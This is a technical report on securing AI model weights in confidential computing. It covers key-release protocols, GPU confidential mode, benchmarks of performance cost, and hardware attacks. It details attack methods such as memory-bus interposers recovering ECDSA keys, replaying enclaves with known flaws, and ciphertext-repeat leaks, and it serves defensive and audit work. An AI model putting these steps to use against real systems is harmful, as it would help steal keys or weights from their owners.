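| The cloud provider's key service | Easiest to set up, and may already support attestation | The provider can reach the key, and a stolen administrator account can change the rules |
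| The developer's own server | An intruder in the cloud account can't edit the release policy | The developer must secure the server and its connection, and check attestation correctly |
| Inside the inference TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | The same engineering work, plus the problem of preserving the key across restarts |

They illustrate the first weakness with a stolen Amazon Web Services administrator account. The thief finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which key protects them, edits that key's policy to add their own access, and asks the key service to decrypt the weights. The encryption works as designed throughout, and the only traces are the policy edit and the decryption requests, so the developer has to log both and review the logs.

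According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements effectively call for the third location for models that need SL4 or SL5. Some TEEs have no persistent storage, so the only copy of the key may be in the memory of a program that must never stop. An operator who keeps a spare copy for emergencies has to protect it as well as the original.

For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. This suits a model that runs for weeks on the same machines, but works poorly for a service that starts and stops servers as demand changes, because each new server needs the key.

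### Moving weights between sites

Weights usually leave the training cluster before anyone has encrypted them for inference. A training run also saves intermediate copies, called checkpoints, and a late checkpoint is nearly as valuable as the finished model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer either secure the training machines as well as possible and destroy the plaintext weights immediately after encrypting them, or run the last stages of training inside a TEE and encrypt the weights there.

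The encrypted shards can cross any network. TLS adds a second layer that hides file names and lets the receiver check which server it is talking to. The protection ends if a machine at the destination decrypts the shards and passes plaintext to other machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* says that Confidential Containers, a system for running programs inside TEEs, leaves network connections and suitable storage to the application. An operator therefore has to encrypt links between protected machines separately, including the fast links inside a cluster.

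An attacker may also copy the encrypted files now and wait for a way to read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this "harvest now, decrypt later" attack among the risks of storing weights for a long time. Weights can stay sensitive after a developer retires the model, because they let an attacker decode any KV caches recorded while the model was in use.

AES with 256-bit keys should withstand the known quantum attacks, but a large quantum computer could break public-key cryptography based on RSA or elliptic curves. If TLS uses one of these methods to agree on a session key, an attacker who records the traffic may later recover everything sent over the connection. Shards that were already encrypted before being sent should stay protected unless the attacker also recovers the message that delivers their key.

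ML-KEM, which the US standards institute NIST approved in 2024, is a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers. In the medium-sized version, ML-KEM-768, the two parties exchange about 2.3 kilobytes, which is negligible next to the size of the weights. BriefGlance's *Corvex Launches Hardware-Enforced AI Model Protection for Third-Party Clouds*, a summary of a vendor's announcement, reports that the cloud company Corvex uses this version in a weight-protection product launched in March 2026. A developer should also check how the stored data keys are wrapped. If K is an RSA key, the wrapped keys stored beside the shards are open to the same future quantum attack, however well TLS protected the transfer.

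### One key release, message by message

Two published designs show how a server obtains the key. One comes from Confidential Containers, an open-source project for Kubernetes, which is software that runs programs across many machines. Kubernetes groups programs into units called pods, and Confidential Containers puts each pod in its own confidential VM. The project's *KBS Attestation Protocol* defines the messages between the VM and the key broker.

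The other design is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential-computing vendor OPAQUE released as a developer preview in September 2026. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the hardware evidence and software measurements that a server must present. A measurement is a fingerprint of the software that the hardware reports during attestation. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest.

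The two designs use much the same exchange. In the Confidential Containers version:

1. The VM contacts the broker over HTTPS and states which kind of TEE it runs in, such as Intel TDX.
2. The broker replies with a challenge, a nonce that it has not used before, and a cookie that identifies the session.
3. The VM creates a temporary pair of keys. The private key stays in protected memory, and the public key becomes the transport key for this exchange.
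4. The CPU signs a report that contains the software measurement and a hash of the nonce and transport key. If the policy also covers the GPU, the VM adds the GPU's signed evidence.
5. An attestation service checks the signatures and the nonce, and compares the measurements with approved values. If all is well, the broker returns a signed token with the results.
6. The VM presents the token and asks for a particular key. The broker checks whether its policy allows this workload to have it.
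7. The broker encrypts the key so that only the private key from step 3 can open it, and sends it.

The VM can now unwrap the data keys, decrypt the shards, check the developer's signature and load the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's variant, the VM sends the wrapped data key to the broker, which unwraps it and sends it back, so the master key never leaves the broker.

Steps 3 and 7 stop an attacker from using another server's evidence to obtain the key. If the attacker passes the challenge to an honest server and relays its answer, the broker accepts the evidence but seals the key to the honest server's transport key, so the attacker can't open it. HTTPS alone would not prevent this attack, since the attacker would be at the far end of the encrypted connection. The protocol supports only RSA and elliptic-curve transport keys, so the sealed key must also travel over a quantum-resistant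 HTTPS connection if the weights need to stay secret for many years.

The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Without it, a broker could release the key to the weights based on a report about software that the server no longer runs. The attacker would still need the private key from that earlier session, but might have obtained it through a flaw in the old software. An auditor can test the broker by saving the evidence from one session and checking that the broker refuses it in another.

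To save time, the protocol lets a VM that has attested once request more keys until its cookie or token expires. An operator who wants recent evidence has to keep those lifetimes short.

The broker should check evidence from the GPU as well as the CPU, because a genuine confidential VM may have an ordinary GPU attached. If the broker checks only the CPU, the VM can receive the key and copy the weights into GPU memory that the host may be able to read.

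Steps 5 and 6 apply separate rules. The *Policies* page in the documentation for Trustee, the project's broker software, distinguishes an attestation policy from a resource policy. The attestation policy determines whether the machine is in a valid state, and the resource policy determines which secrets a workload may have. An operator can configure one correctly and still make a mistake in the other.

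### Approving too much software

*Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), from the cloud vendor kvant, points out that a valid attestation report from genuine hardware doesn't make the software trustworthy. Somebody has to decide which measurements to accept, and if the policy accepts too many, the wrong program gets the key.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a case from the company's own product, in which one confidential VM contains a whole Kubernetes node with many pods. The hardware measures the VM when it starts, before anyone knows which pods will run in it, so two pods with different programs present the same attestation. If the broker relied on that measurement alone, any pod could fetch another pod's secrets, including the key to a licensed model. The company therefore decided it had to add each workload's identity to the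 evidence.

Giving each pod its own VM, as Confidential Containers does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The VM downloads its container images after it starts, so the launch measurement doesn't by itself identify the program that will handle the weights. The operator also needs measured configuration settings that name the permitted images. The protocol's field for these settings is optional.

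Normal use won't reveal an over-broad policy because the intended program still receives its key, so the operator has to test with a program that should be refused. For example, the public demonstration of the Weight Custody Manifest requests a key with an approved measurement, then with a changed one, and the broker refuses the second request because the new measurement isn't on the list. An operator should repeat this test on the real system with a slightly modified server program, and with the approved program under different settings.

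Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two further mistakes that such a test can catch. One is releasing the key to a TEE in debug mode, where an attacker can inspect the running program. The other is leaving an old program on the approved list after someone finds a security flaw in it. An attacker who controls a suitable machine can start the old version, let it produce a genuine attestation, and use the flaw to take the weights. They call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

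Even a narrow policy depends on someone having reviewed the program. If the approved server has a function that exports weights, it will still pass attestation. The model's owner and the provider can both read the source code, but they also need to know that the measured program came from it. With a reproducible build, each party can compile the same source, get an identical file, and calculate the expected measurement independently. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend including as little third-party software as possible, since a flaw in any of it may expose the weights.

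### Plaintext left behind

Even when the key is released correctly, weights can leak through the operating system's page cache. When a program reads a file, the system keeps a copy in this cache, which uses spare memory, to speed up the next read. If the host decrypts the weights through its own disk encryption, the cached copy is plaintext that the host operator can read, and it may remain in memory after the program has finished. The confidential VM can avoid this by fetching the encrypted shards and decrypting them itself, so that the host's page cache contains only ciphertext.

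Snapshots carry a similar risk, because a snapshot of an ordinary VM can save its memory to disk, including the weights and the key. The host can't read a confidential VM's memory this way, but a disk snapshot still captures any plaintext file the VM has written to an unencrypted virtual disk, even if the VM later deletes it. Backups also capture such files and may keep them for years.

After a failure, the operating system may write a program's memory to a crash dump, a file that engineers use to find the fault. In a confidential VM, this happens inside the protected boundary, so the dump contains plaintext. It may include the key and any weights still in host memory. The operator should switch these dumps off or encrypt them with a key that stays in the TEE, and should keep decrypted weights out of temporary files.

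An auditor can look for such leaks with a dummy model whose weights repeat a distinctive pattern. After loading it, the auditor takes a snapshot, runs the backup, forces a crash, and searches every disk and dump for the pattern. A match shows where real weights would leak. Finding no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because software may have compressed or rearranged the data.

### What the Weight Custody Manifest's tests leave open

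OPAQUE published 91 test cases with the manifest, and its reference software passes all of them. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, these tests check the protocol's logic against artificial certificates but do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server in one Python process without a TEE, using invented evidence and a placeholder key, and it loads no weights.

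A passing result therefore shows that the code makes the right decision when its inputs are authentic, but gives no evidence that a particular server keeps weights secret. Siddique makes the same distinction and calls the tests a self-test, not independent certification. He adds that the demonstration doesn't cover the sealed delivery of the key, the part that stops an attacker from relaying evidence.

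OPAQUE also says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. That is better evidence, but it comes from the company that designed the system, so a developer who plans to use the manifest needs to repeat the test on the machines that will hold the weights. Even if that test succeeds, a broker can't tell a genuine signature from one an attacker has made with an attestation key extracted from the hardware.

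### Replacing keys and withdrawing permission

The Weight Custody Manifest requires a server to renew its permission at regular intervals. If renewal fails, the server must stop answering requests and wipe its key. This lets the developer end a licence or withdraw a faulty version, but it also means an outage at the broker can take the model offline.

The server's software has to enforce this rule, so an attacker who has taken over that software can ignore it. A host operator who controls the server's clock may also be able to delay the expiry. The Agentic AI Foundation article notes that a state change in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been wiped from memory. The decrypted weights must be wiped too, since the model runs without the key once they are loaded.

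Revocation can't recall weights that someone has already copied in plaintext. If an attacker has the old master key and the old wrapped data keys, rewrapping those data keys under a new master key doesn't help, because the attacker can already unwrap them. The developer has to choose new data keys and encrypt all 140 GB again. That protects the new files, but an attacker who kept a copy of the old ones can still read them.

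## Protecting weights and KV caches while the GPU uses them

After a server decrypts the weights, it must send them to the GPU over a link that the host operator can tap. Confidential GPU mode protects this link and the GPU's memory. NVIDIA introduced the mode in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and developed it further in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, B300 and RTX Pro 6000.

NVIDIA has published few details of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it on an H100. The team, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepted calls made by the closed-source software, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

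### One matrix on its way to the GPU

Take the matrix W_K from the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which fills 8 MiB at 2 bytes per number. It reaches the GPU in five steps:

1. The confidential VM holds the matrix in its private memory, which neither the host nor the GPU can read.
2. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the matrix with AES-GCM, under a key it shares with the GPU. It writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), an area of ordinary memory that the GPU and the host can both read.
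3. A copy engine, a unit in the GPU that moves data, fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe link.
4. The copy engine checks the authentication tag, decrypts the matrix, and writes it to the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.
5. The GPU's arithmetic units read the matrix from there.

A KV-cache block that moves to host memory takes the same route in reverse. Once an arithmetic unit has used the protected region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside that region, so a faulty GPU program can't write plaintext weights directly into the staging buffer.

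Steps 2 to 4 are partly inferred, because the relevant part of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, is closed source. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the right keys and call an encryption library, but could not trace the data through it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. They copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 to the CPU and counted 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, enough to cover all the data. If uploads use pieces of the same size, W_K is sent to the GPU in about 16 pieces.

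### Session keys and GPU attestation

Three processors inside the GPU prepare it for this exchange. The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU. SEC2 checks signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory. According to the patents, SEC2 also switches on confidential mode and produces the attestation report, though an NVIDIA talk attributed both jobs to the Foundation Security Processor. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the discrepancy doesn't affect security.

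The driver in the VM and the GSP then agree on a master secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware devices. They derive 44 keys from this secret. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has four keys, one for each combination of direction (to or from the GPU) and privilege level (driver or application). The other 12 keys protect traffic with the GSP and SEC2.

Each channel also keeps a counter for each direction and increases it after every message, so a replayed message fails authentication. Channels on the same copy engine share keys, so their counters must never produce the same nonce.

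A verifier in the VM begins attestation by checking that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA burns a unique secret into every GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier checks the chain against its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether any certificate has been revoked.

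During attestation, the GPU sends a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares these measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. If they match, the user can set the GPU to accept work. The owner of the weights therefore relies on NVIDIA for the hardware, the firmware, the reference values and the revocation list. According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once at startup and adds no delay to individual requests.

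Confidential mode also puts a firewall between the host and the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register window from the host. They found that 99.78% of positions returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, and Gu and colleagues have asked the company why the registers need to remain visible.

### What the host can still see

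Gu and colleagues found six paths between the VM and the GPU. On most of them, the host operator can see or change something besides the encrypted contents.

| Path | What it carries | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management requests and replies | Encrypted contents, but readable headers and alterable queue positions |
| Transfers through the GSP | Small amounts of driver data | Encrypted contents, but timing that depends on size |
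| Fault reports | Records of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted contents, but a visible pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory | Page moves and address-table updates | Mostly encrypted, but SEC2's command queue is readable and alterable |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | Signed but readable orders, and an alterable completion signal |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, caches and GPU programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

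The first path has the clearest leak. The driver keeps a table of memory addresses in the shared area, and the table is easy to find because its first entry is its own address. An attacker can use it to locate the command queues, where readable headers can reveal what kind of request is in progress. By changing the queue positions, the attacker may also be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands. On the second path, transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer may be able to estimate a transfer's size from its duration.

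Gu and colleagues did not extract any weights or conversations this way. But their results give limited assurance about the CUDA path, which carries both, because it is the path they could inspect least.

They disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team but do not report a response. They note that newer drivers sign memory-wiping commands with a separate key instead of reusing a general one, but do not say whether the disclosure prompted this change. A second new key, which could encrypt those commands, was not yet in use.

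### Is GPU memory encrypted?

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, write that weights and KV caches stay encrypted in GPU memory. But Yin and Wang, who also work for a vendor, Phala, write in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) that access control closes off the protected region and the data inside is not encrypted.

For the H100, the second description is right. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also lists the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU, as unencrypted.

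The evidence for Blackwell is weaker. Chrapek and colleagues say that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, encrypts its HBM, but they did not test one. Yin and Wang rely on Gu and colleagues' analysis of the H100, and Asad and Grunseid measured speed without auditing security. Speed measurements can't show whether the memory is encrypted, because hardware encryption can cause little slowdown. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed and reached 91.2% in a memory test. Intel's TDX encrypts a VM's memory, and Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of only 3 to 7% compared with an ordinary VM. Until NVIDIA documents encryption of Blackwell's memory, an operator should assume that the memory holds plaintext.

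How much memory encryption matters depends on the attacker. The firewall keeps the host operator out with or without it, but if the firewall had a flaw, unencrypted memory would have no second barrier. The next customer to use the GPU should find nothing, because SEC2 can delete the session keys and wipe the memory before the host can see it again. Encryption would not stop an attacker who takes over the VM, since the hardware would decrypt the memory for any program the VM is allowed to run.

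Plaintext in GPU memory is a weakness against attackers with physical access, though hard to exploit. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the HBM, and Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This reasoning doesn't apply to the RTX Pro 6000, because its GDDR7 memory is in separate chips on the circuit board. If these chips hold plaintext, an attacker can reach their connections without opening the GPU package. Attacks on the CPU's memory bus are a separate threat.

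### Models that need several GPUs

GPUs that share a model exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast GPU-to-GPU connection, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. At first, the software for Hopper's confidential mode supported only one GPU per VM. NVIDIA then added Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one VM all eight GPUs and all four switches in a server. According to NVIDIA, attestation in this mode covers both the GPUs and the switches, but the mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance.

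Other customers can't read the plaintext on those links because they have no GPU in the same server. However, an attacker who taps a link or a switch can read it, and Gu and colleagues include this attack in the threat model. The traffic includes hidden states, from which an attacker who knows the weights can often reconstruct a prompt. Protected PCIe is therefore a poor choice where an attacker might gain physical access. It also forces the operator to give a whole server to one customer.

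Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic. According to an answer in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the hardware that does this works at or near the full speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid measured a somewhat larger slowdown on four B200s. Transfers by copy engines lost 11 to 12% of their bandwidth, and transfers by arithmetic units lost 18%. The delay for a small write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. They report a loss of about 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs combine or exchange results, but their bandwidth figures imply 13% for one such operation and 16% for another.

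How an operator divides the model across GPUs affects how much of this overhead reaches the user. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across GPUs, which must then combine their results in every layer. Expert parallelism places different groups of weights on different GPUs, which suits mixture-of-experts models because they use only some of their weights for each token. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, a model that used tensor parallelism for attention lost 14.5% of its throughput in confidential mode, while another that used expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism lost 1.9%. The comparison is only suggestive because the models and the number of GPUs also differed, but the loss grew with prompt length for the first model and shrank for the second.

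Several customers can share the switches on a B300 server. The host operator runs Fabric Manager, a program that divides the eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs side by side with two GPUs each, and each VM saw only its own GPUs. Copies between GPUs in the same VM reached 510 GB/s. They did not run workloads on groups of four or eight.

Each customer can attest the VM and the GPUs and check whether the links work, but can't verify which version of Fabric Manager set up the group or where the switches will send its traffic. The host operator therefore controls part of the system that attestation doesn't cover. If each pair of GPUs shares a key that the switches lack, as Gu and colleagues say confidential multi-GPU systems require, misrouted data would still be unreadable. The host could still interrupt the traffic or study its volume. Yin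 and Wang did not test a deliberately misconfigured switch. To close the gap, they suggest running Fabric Manager in an attested VM and signing the routing tables.

### Direct access to private memory

The staging buffer is necessary because the GPU can't read the VM's private memory. Trusted I/O would remove the need for it. Under the TDISP standard, a confidential VM checks a device's identity and firmware before admitting it to the trusted environment. The PCIe hardware then encrypts the link, and the device can read and write private memory directly. The CPU must also support this, which Intel does through TDX Connect and AMD through SEV-TIO.

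Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. A compromised GPU might read any private memory the VM has opened to it, whereas with a staging buffer it receives only what the VM sends.

NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell lists both direct access and bounce buffers, but the software for direct access is not ready. Gu and colleagues cite release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver, in which both generations still support only bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, from February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid reported that TDISP was not yet shipping on the hardware and drivers they tested.

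In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA says the Vera Rubin NVL72, from the generation after Blackwell, offers confidential computing across a whole rack at close to unencrypted speed. The independent and vendor measurements below don't test this marketing claim because they cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

### Why transfers cost more than computation

The GPU works on its protected memory much as it would without confidential mode, so matrix multiplication barely slows down. Moving data between the CPU and GPU takes extra work because the sender encrypts the data, the data passes through the staging buffer, and the receiver decrypts it. The CPU does its encryption and decryption in software. Yin and Wang measured uploads to a B300 at 11.3 GB/s in confidential mode and 55.5 GB/s without it.

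Asad and Grunseid trace the limit to a single CPU core. One core could encrypt about 13.9 GB/s at best, and their B200 transfers reached about 10 GB/s. Extra threads didn't help, and with 16 threads uploads fell to 5.4 GB/s. Yin and Wang got higher speeds on an RTX Pro 6000 by opening several CUDA contexts, which are separate sessions with the GPU. Total upload speed rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. The results are compatible because Asad and Grunseid used only one context.

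Confidential mode also makes starting work on the GPU slower. Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds for each program launch on a B200, compared with 3.45 normally. One decode step of a 9-billion-weight model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 2.28 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, and they calculate that about 185 launches account for the difference. A CUDA graph reduces this delay by recording a series of launches and replaying them with one command. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made a decode step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

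Asad and Grunseid attribute the slower launches to an encrypted command channel to the GSP. This explanation fits poorly with Gu and colleagues' finding that the GSP communicates only with the kernel driver, while CUDA mostly handles launches outside that driver. The measured delay doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right.

The largest losses come from the GPU sitting idle between steps. A serving program normally copies the latest tokens back to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, even a copy set to run in the background blocks the program until the transfer is complete, which delays the next step. On a B200 running Qwen3-8B for 64 simultaneous requests, Asad and Grunseid saw GPU utilisation fall from 74% to 57%.

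### How long does a small copy take?

The two vendor papers seem to differ widely on the fixed overhead of a copy. Asad and Grunseid give 3 to 6 microseconds, while Yin and Wang give about 330.

The lower figure covers only the CPU time spent in the encryption library. In the same test, 4 KB copies ran at 0.13 GB/s, so each one took about 31 microseconds in total. Yin and Wang got a similar result with 32-byte copies, which took 40 microseconds each in confidential mode and 17 without it.

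Yin and Wang estimated the 330-microsecond figure from timings in the VM, including a profile of a busy vLLM server, and did not trace the driver or the copy engine. In that profile, operations that allocated new memory and then copied it to the GPU averaged 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode and 32 outside it. Copies into existing buffers took 31 microseconds in confidential mode and 25 outside it.

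Memory allocation doesn't seem to be the cause, because reusing the buffers didn't make the server faster. The server did speed up when Yin and Wang stopped it from trying to overlap its transfers. The slow operations therefore probably include time spent waiting for other transfers, and 330 microseconds is a poor estimate for a single copy on an idle link. A planner would do better to start from 30 to 40 microseconds and measure any waiting on the actual server.

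### What confidential serving costs

Published losses range from about 1% to nearly 40%, mainly because of differences in software and workload. Three of the five studies in the table come from NVIDIA, Phala and Confidential.ai, which sell confidential-computing products or services. Chrapek and colleagues work at ETH Zurich and received funding from Intel. The fifth study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), comes from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of the slower, confidential result. The table gives them as a share of the normal result, as the other studies do.

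| Study | GPU and software | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s, tuned SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 (mixture of experts) | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s, tuned SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.8–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, stock SGLang | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Two dense models | 13–14% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Two mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% |
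| NVIDIA | B300, patched SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100, vLLM | Llama 2 7B | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.0–17.5% |

Asad and Grunseid's best results depend on a modified version of SGLang, another serving program. The main change is to copy tokens in a separate thread, so that the GPU no longer waits. The 1.5% and 2.8–3.6% figures are among their better-supported ones, with five runs in each mode per session. They apply to 32 simultaneous requests with 1,024 input and 2,048 output tokens. With 256 output tokens, a single run on eight GPUs showed a loss of 14.4%, because the encrypted GPU-to-GPU traffic during prefill made up more of the work. A service that classifies documents or gives short answers should plan for the higher figure.

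NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of normal. The results in its table range from 92.5% to 99%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length. The loss is small across this range, but 92.5% is the safer figure for buyers to plan with.

Yin and Wang's B300 results are mostly single runs, since they had the machine for a limited time, but the results are still good evidence of a large effect. An experiment with vLLM's settings traces the effect to the overlap between steps. With its default settings, vLLM served a 27-billion-weight model at 3,550 tokens a second in confidential mode and 4,522 without it. Turning off the overlap raised the confidential figure to 4,104 and lowered the other to 4,153, so confidential mode then reduced throughput by about 1%. The rest of the gap between 4,104 and 4,522 came from losing the overlap. Under the default settings, confidential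 mode slowed the restoring of offloaded KV caches much more than it slowed ordinary decoding.

They also wrote a patch of about 30 lines that moves the waiting to a separate thread. In their tests with 512 simultaneous requests, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 without confidential mode. It therefore closed about half the gap and brought the server to 92% of normal speed. These figures do not support their claim that the patch closes up to 92% of the gap.

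Users may also notice longer delays. At a fixed request rate on the H100, Wang and colleagues found that confidential mode increased average time to first token by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in confidential mode, so a test under light load can underestimate how many GPUs a service needs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a first estimate for similar single-H100 deployments.

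### Loading a model faster

Yin and Wang also cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open model whose weights take 59 GiB, from 287 seconds to 8.4 on a B300. Both times were measured in confidential mode, and they give no loading time without it, though they describe the longer time as a 34-fold slowdown due to that mode. At the 11.3 GB/s they measured for a single context, the weights would cross the link in under 6 seconds, so most of the 287 seconds must have been due to how vLLM's default loader prepares and sends the data.

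Reading the files with eight threads cut the loading time to 57 seconds, and fastsafetensors, an existing fast loader, cut it to 36. Yin and Wang then sent the weights through eight CUDA contexts in parallel, which took 20 seconds. Finally, they opened the contexts before loading began and closed them afterwards, which brought the time down to 8.4 seconds. That figure excludes the 5.2 seconds needed to open the contexts and the 3.9 seconds needed to close them. Times on the RTX Pro 6000 were nearly the same at each of these stages, except that reading with eight threads took 67 seconds.

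An operator who starts servers on demand gets the full benefit only if the contexts can open while the VM does other work, such as fetching the encrypted weights.

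## Attacks by someone who can reach or share the hardware

Confidential GPU mode relies on the confidential VM that controls the GPU, and developers rely on attestation to know that the GPU and VM are genuine. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke both confidential VMs and attestation on widely used Intel and AMD servers. Some of their attacks need a cheap device on the memory bus, while others need only administrator rights. Other researchers have recovered weights from a chip's electromagnetic emissions or read another user's data on shared hardware.

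### Equal data, equal ciphertext

To encrypt a confidential VM's memory, Intel's TDX uses a method called AES-XTS, and AMD's SEV-SNP uses the closely related XEX. Both encrypt 16 bytes at a time. For a block of data P at the physical address a, the ciphertext is

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T_a) ⊕ T_a

K is the secret key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and T_a is a secret value that depends on the address. The formula contains no nonce or counter, so the same data at the same address give the same ciphertext until the key changes. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

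Suppose a program keeps a 0 or a 1 in each of two blocks, A and B. The ciphertexts below are invented.

| Moment | Data in A | Ciphertext of A | Data in B | Ciphertext of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7c… | 0 | e1… |
| 2 | 1 | 3f… | 0 | e1… |
| 3 | 0 | 7c… | 1 | 52… |

Someone who sees only the ciphertexts can't tell that A and B both start at 0, because their addresses differ. But A's ciphertext is the same at moments 1 and 3, so its data must be the same too. An attacker who learns what A contained at moment 1 can recognise that value whenever it returns to A, and can build a dictionary of ciphertexts by doing this repeatedly.

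A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of weights holds eight 16-bit numbers that the attacker doesn't know and that never change, so repetition reveals almost nothing about them. Cryptographic keys are more exposed, because software often processes them a few bits at a time.

### Reading keys from the memory bus

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket and recorded the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker must also control the host's operating system to move the data of interest to the one memory channel the equipment can observe.

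Their main target was the Provisioning Certification Key, with which an Intel CPU vouches for its attestation reports. To sign something, the software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret random number k. It first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects one table entry. Chuang and colleagues recorded the ciphertexts of the table, recognised the selected entries, and so recovered k. In ECDSA, the standard elliptic-curve signature scheme, anyone who knows k can calculate the private key d from a single signature (r, s) on a message with hash h:

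d = (s·k − h) / r  (mod n)

Here n is a public constant of the curve. The attacked machine had all of Intel's updates, and Intel's attestation service rated it "UpToDate".

Researchers extracted OpenSSL signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors. The processors' Ciphertext Hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it does not stop a probe attached to the memory bus from doing so. The stolen keys belonged to software in the VM and were not AMD's attestation keys.

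An attacker may not need an attestation key. All validating machines on the blockchain network Secret share one master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by reading a related key from one machine's memory. A developer who gives every inference server the same key to the weights takes a similar risk. Separate data keys for each site would at least prevent a key stolen at one site from decrypting another site's files.

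Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that alters memory traffic. The Hacker News (2025) describes a $50 device for DDR4, the older type of memory, that behaves normally at first and then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The attacker can save a piece of encrypted memory and put it back later, and the CPU accepts it because the old ciphertext is still valid at that address. According to Intel, this gave the researchers arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. The attack also affects SEV-SNP.

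Repeated ciphertexts can also help an attacker who never opens the server. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that a hypervisor able to read a VM's encrypted memory can watch for repeats. It cites CipherSteal, which uses these repeats to steal the inputs of neural networks inside TEEs. The attack in *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords from SEV-SNP machines. Ciphertext Hiding addresses attacks by the hypervisor, so an operator using AMD hardware should require a processor that has it and check that it is on.

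### What a stolen attestation key allows

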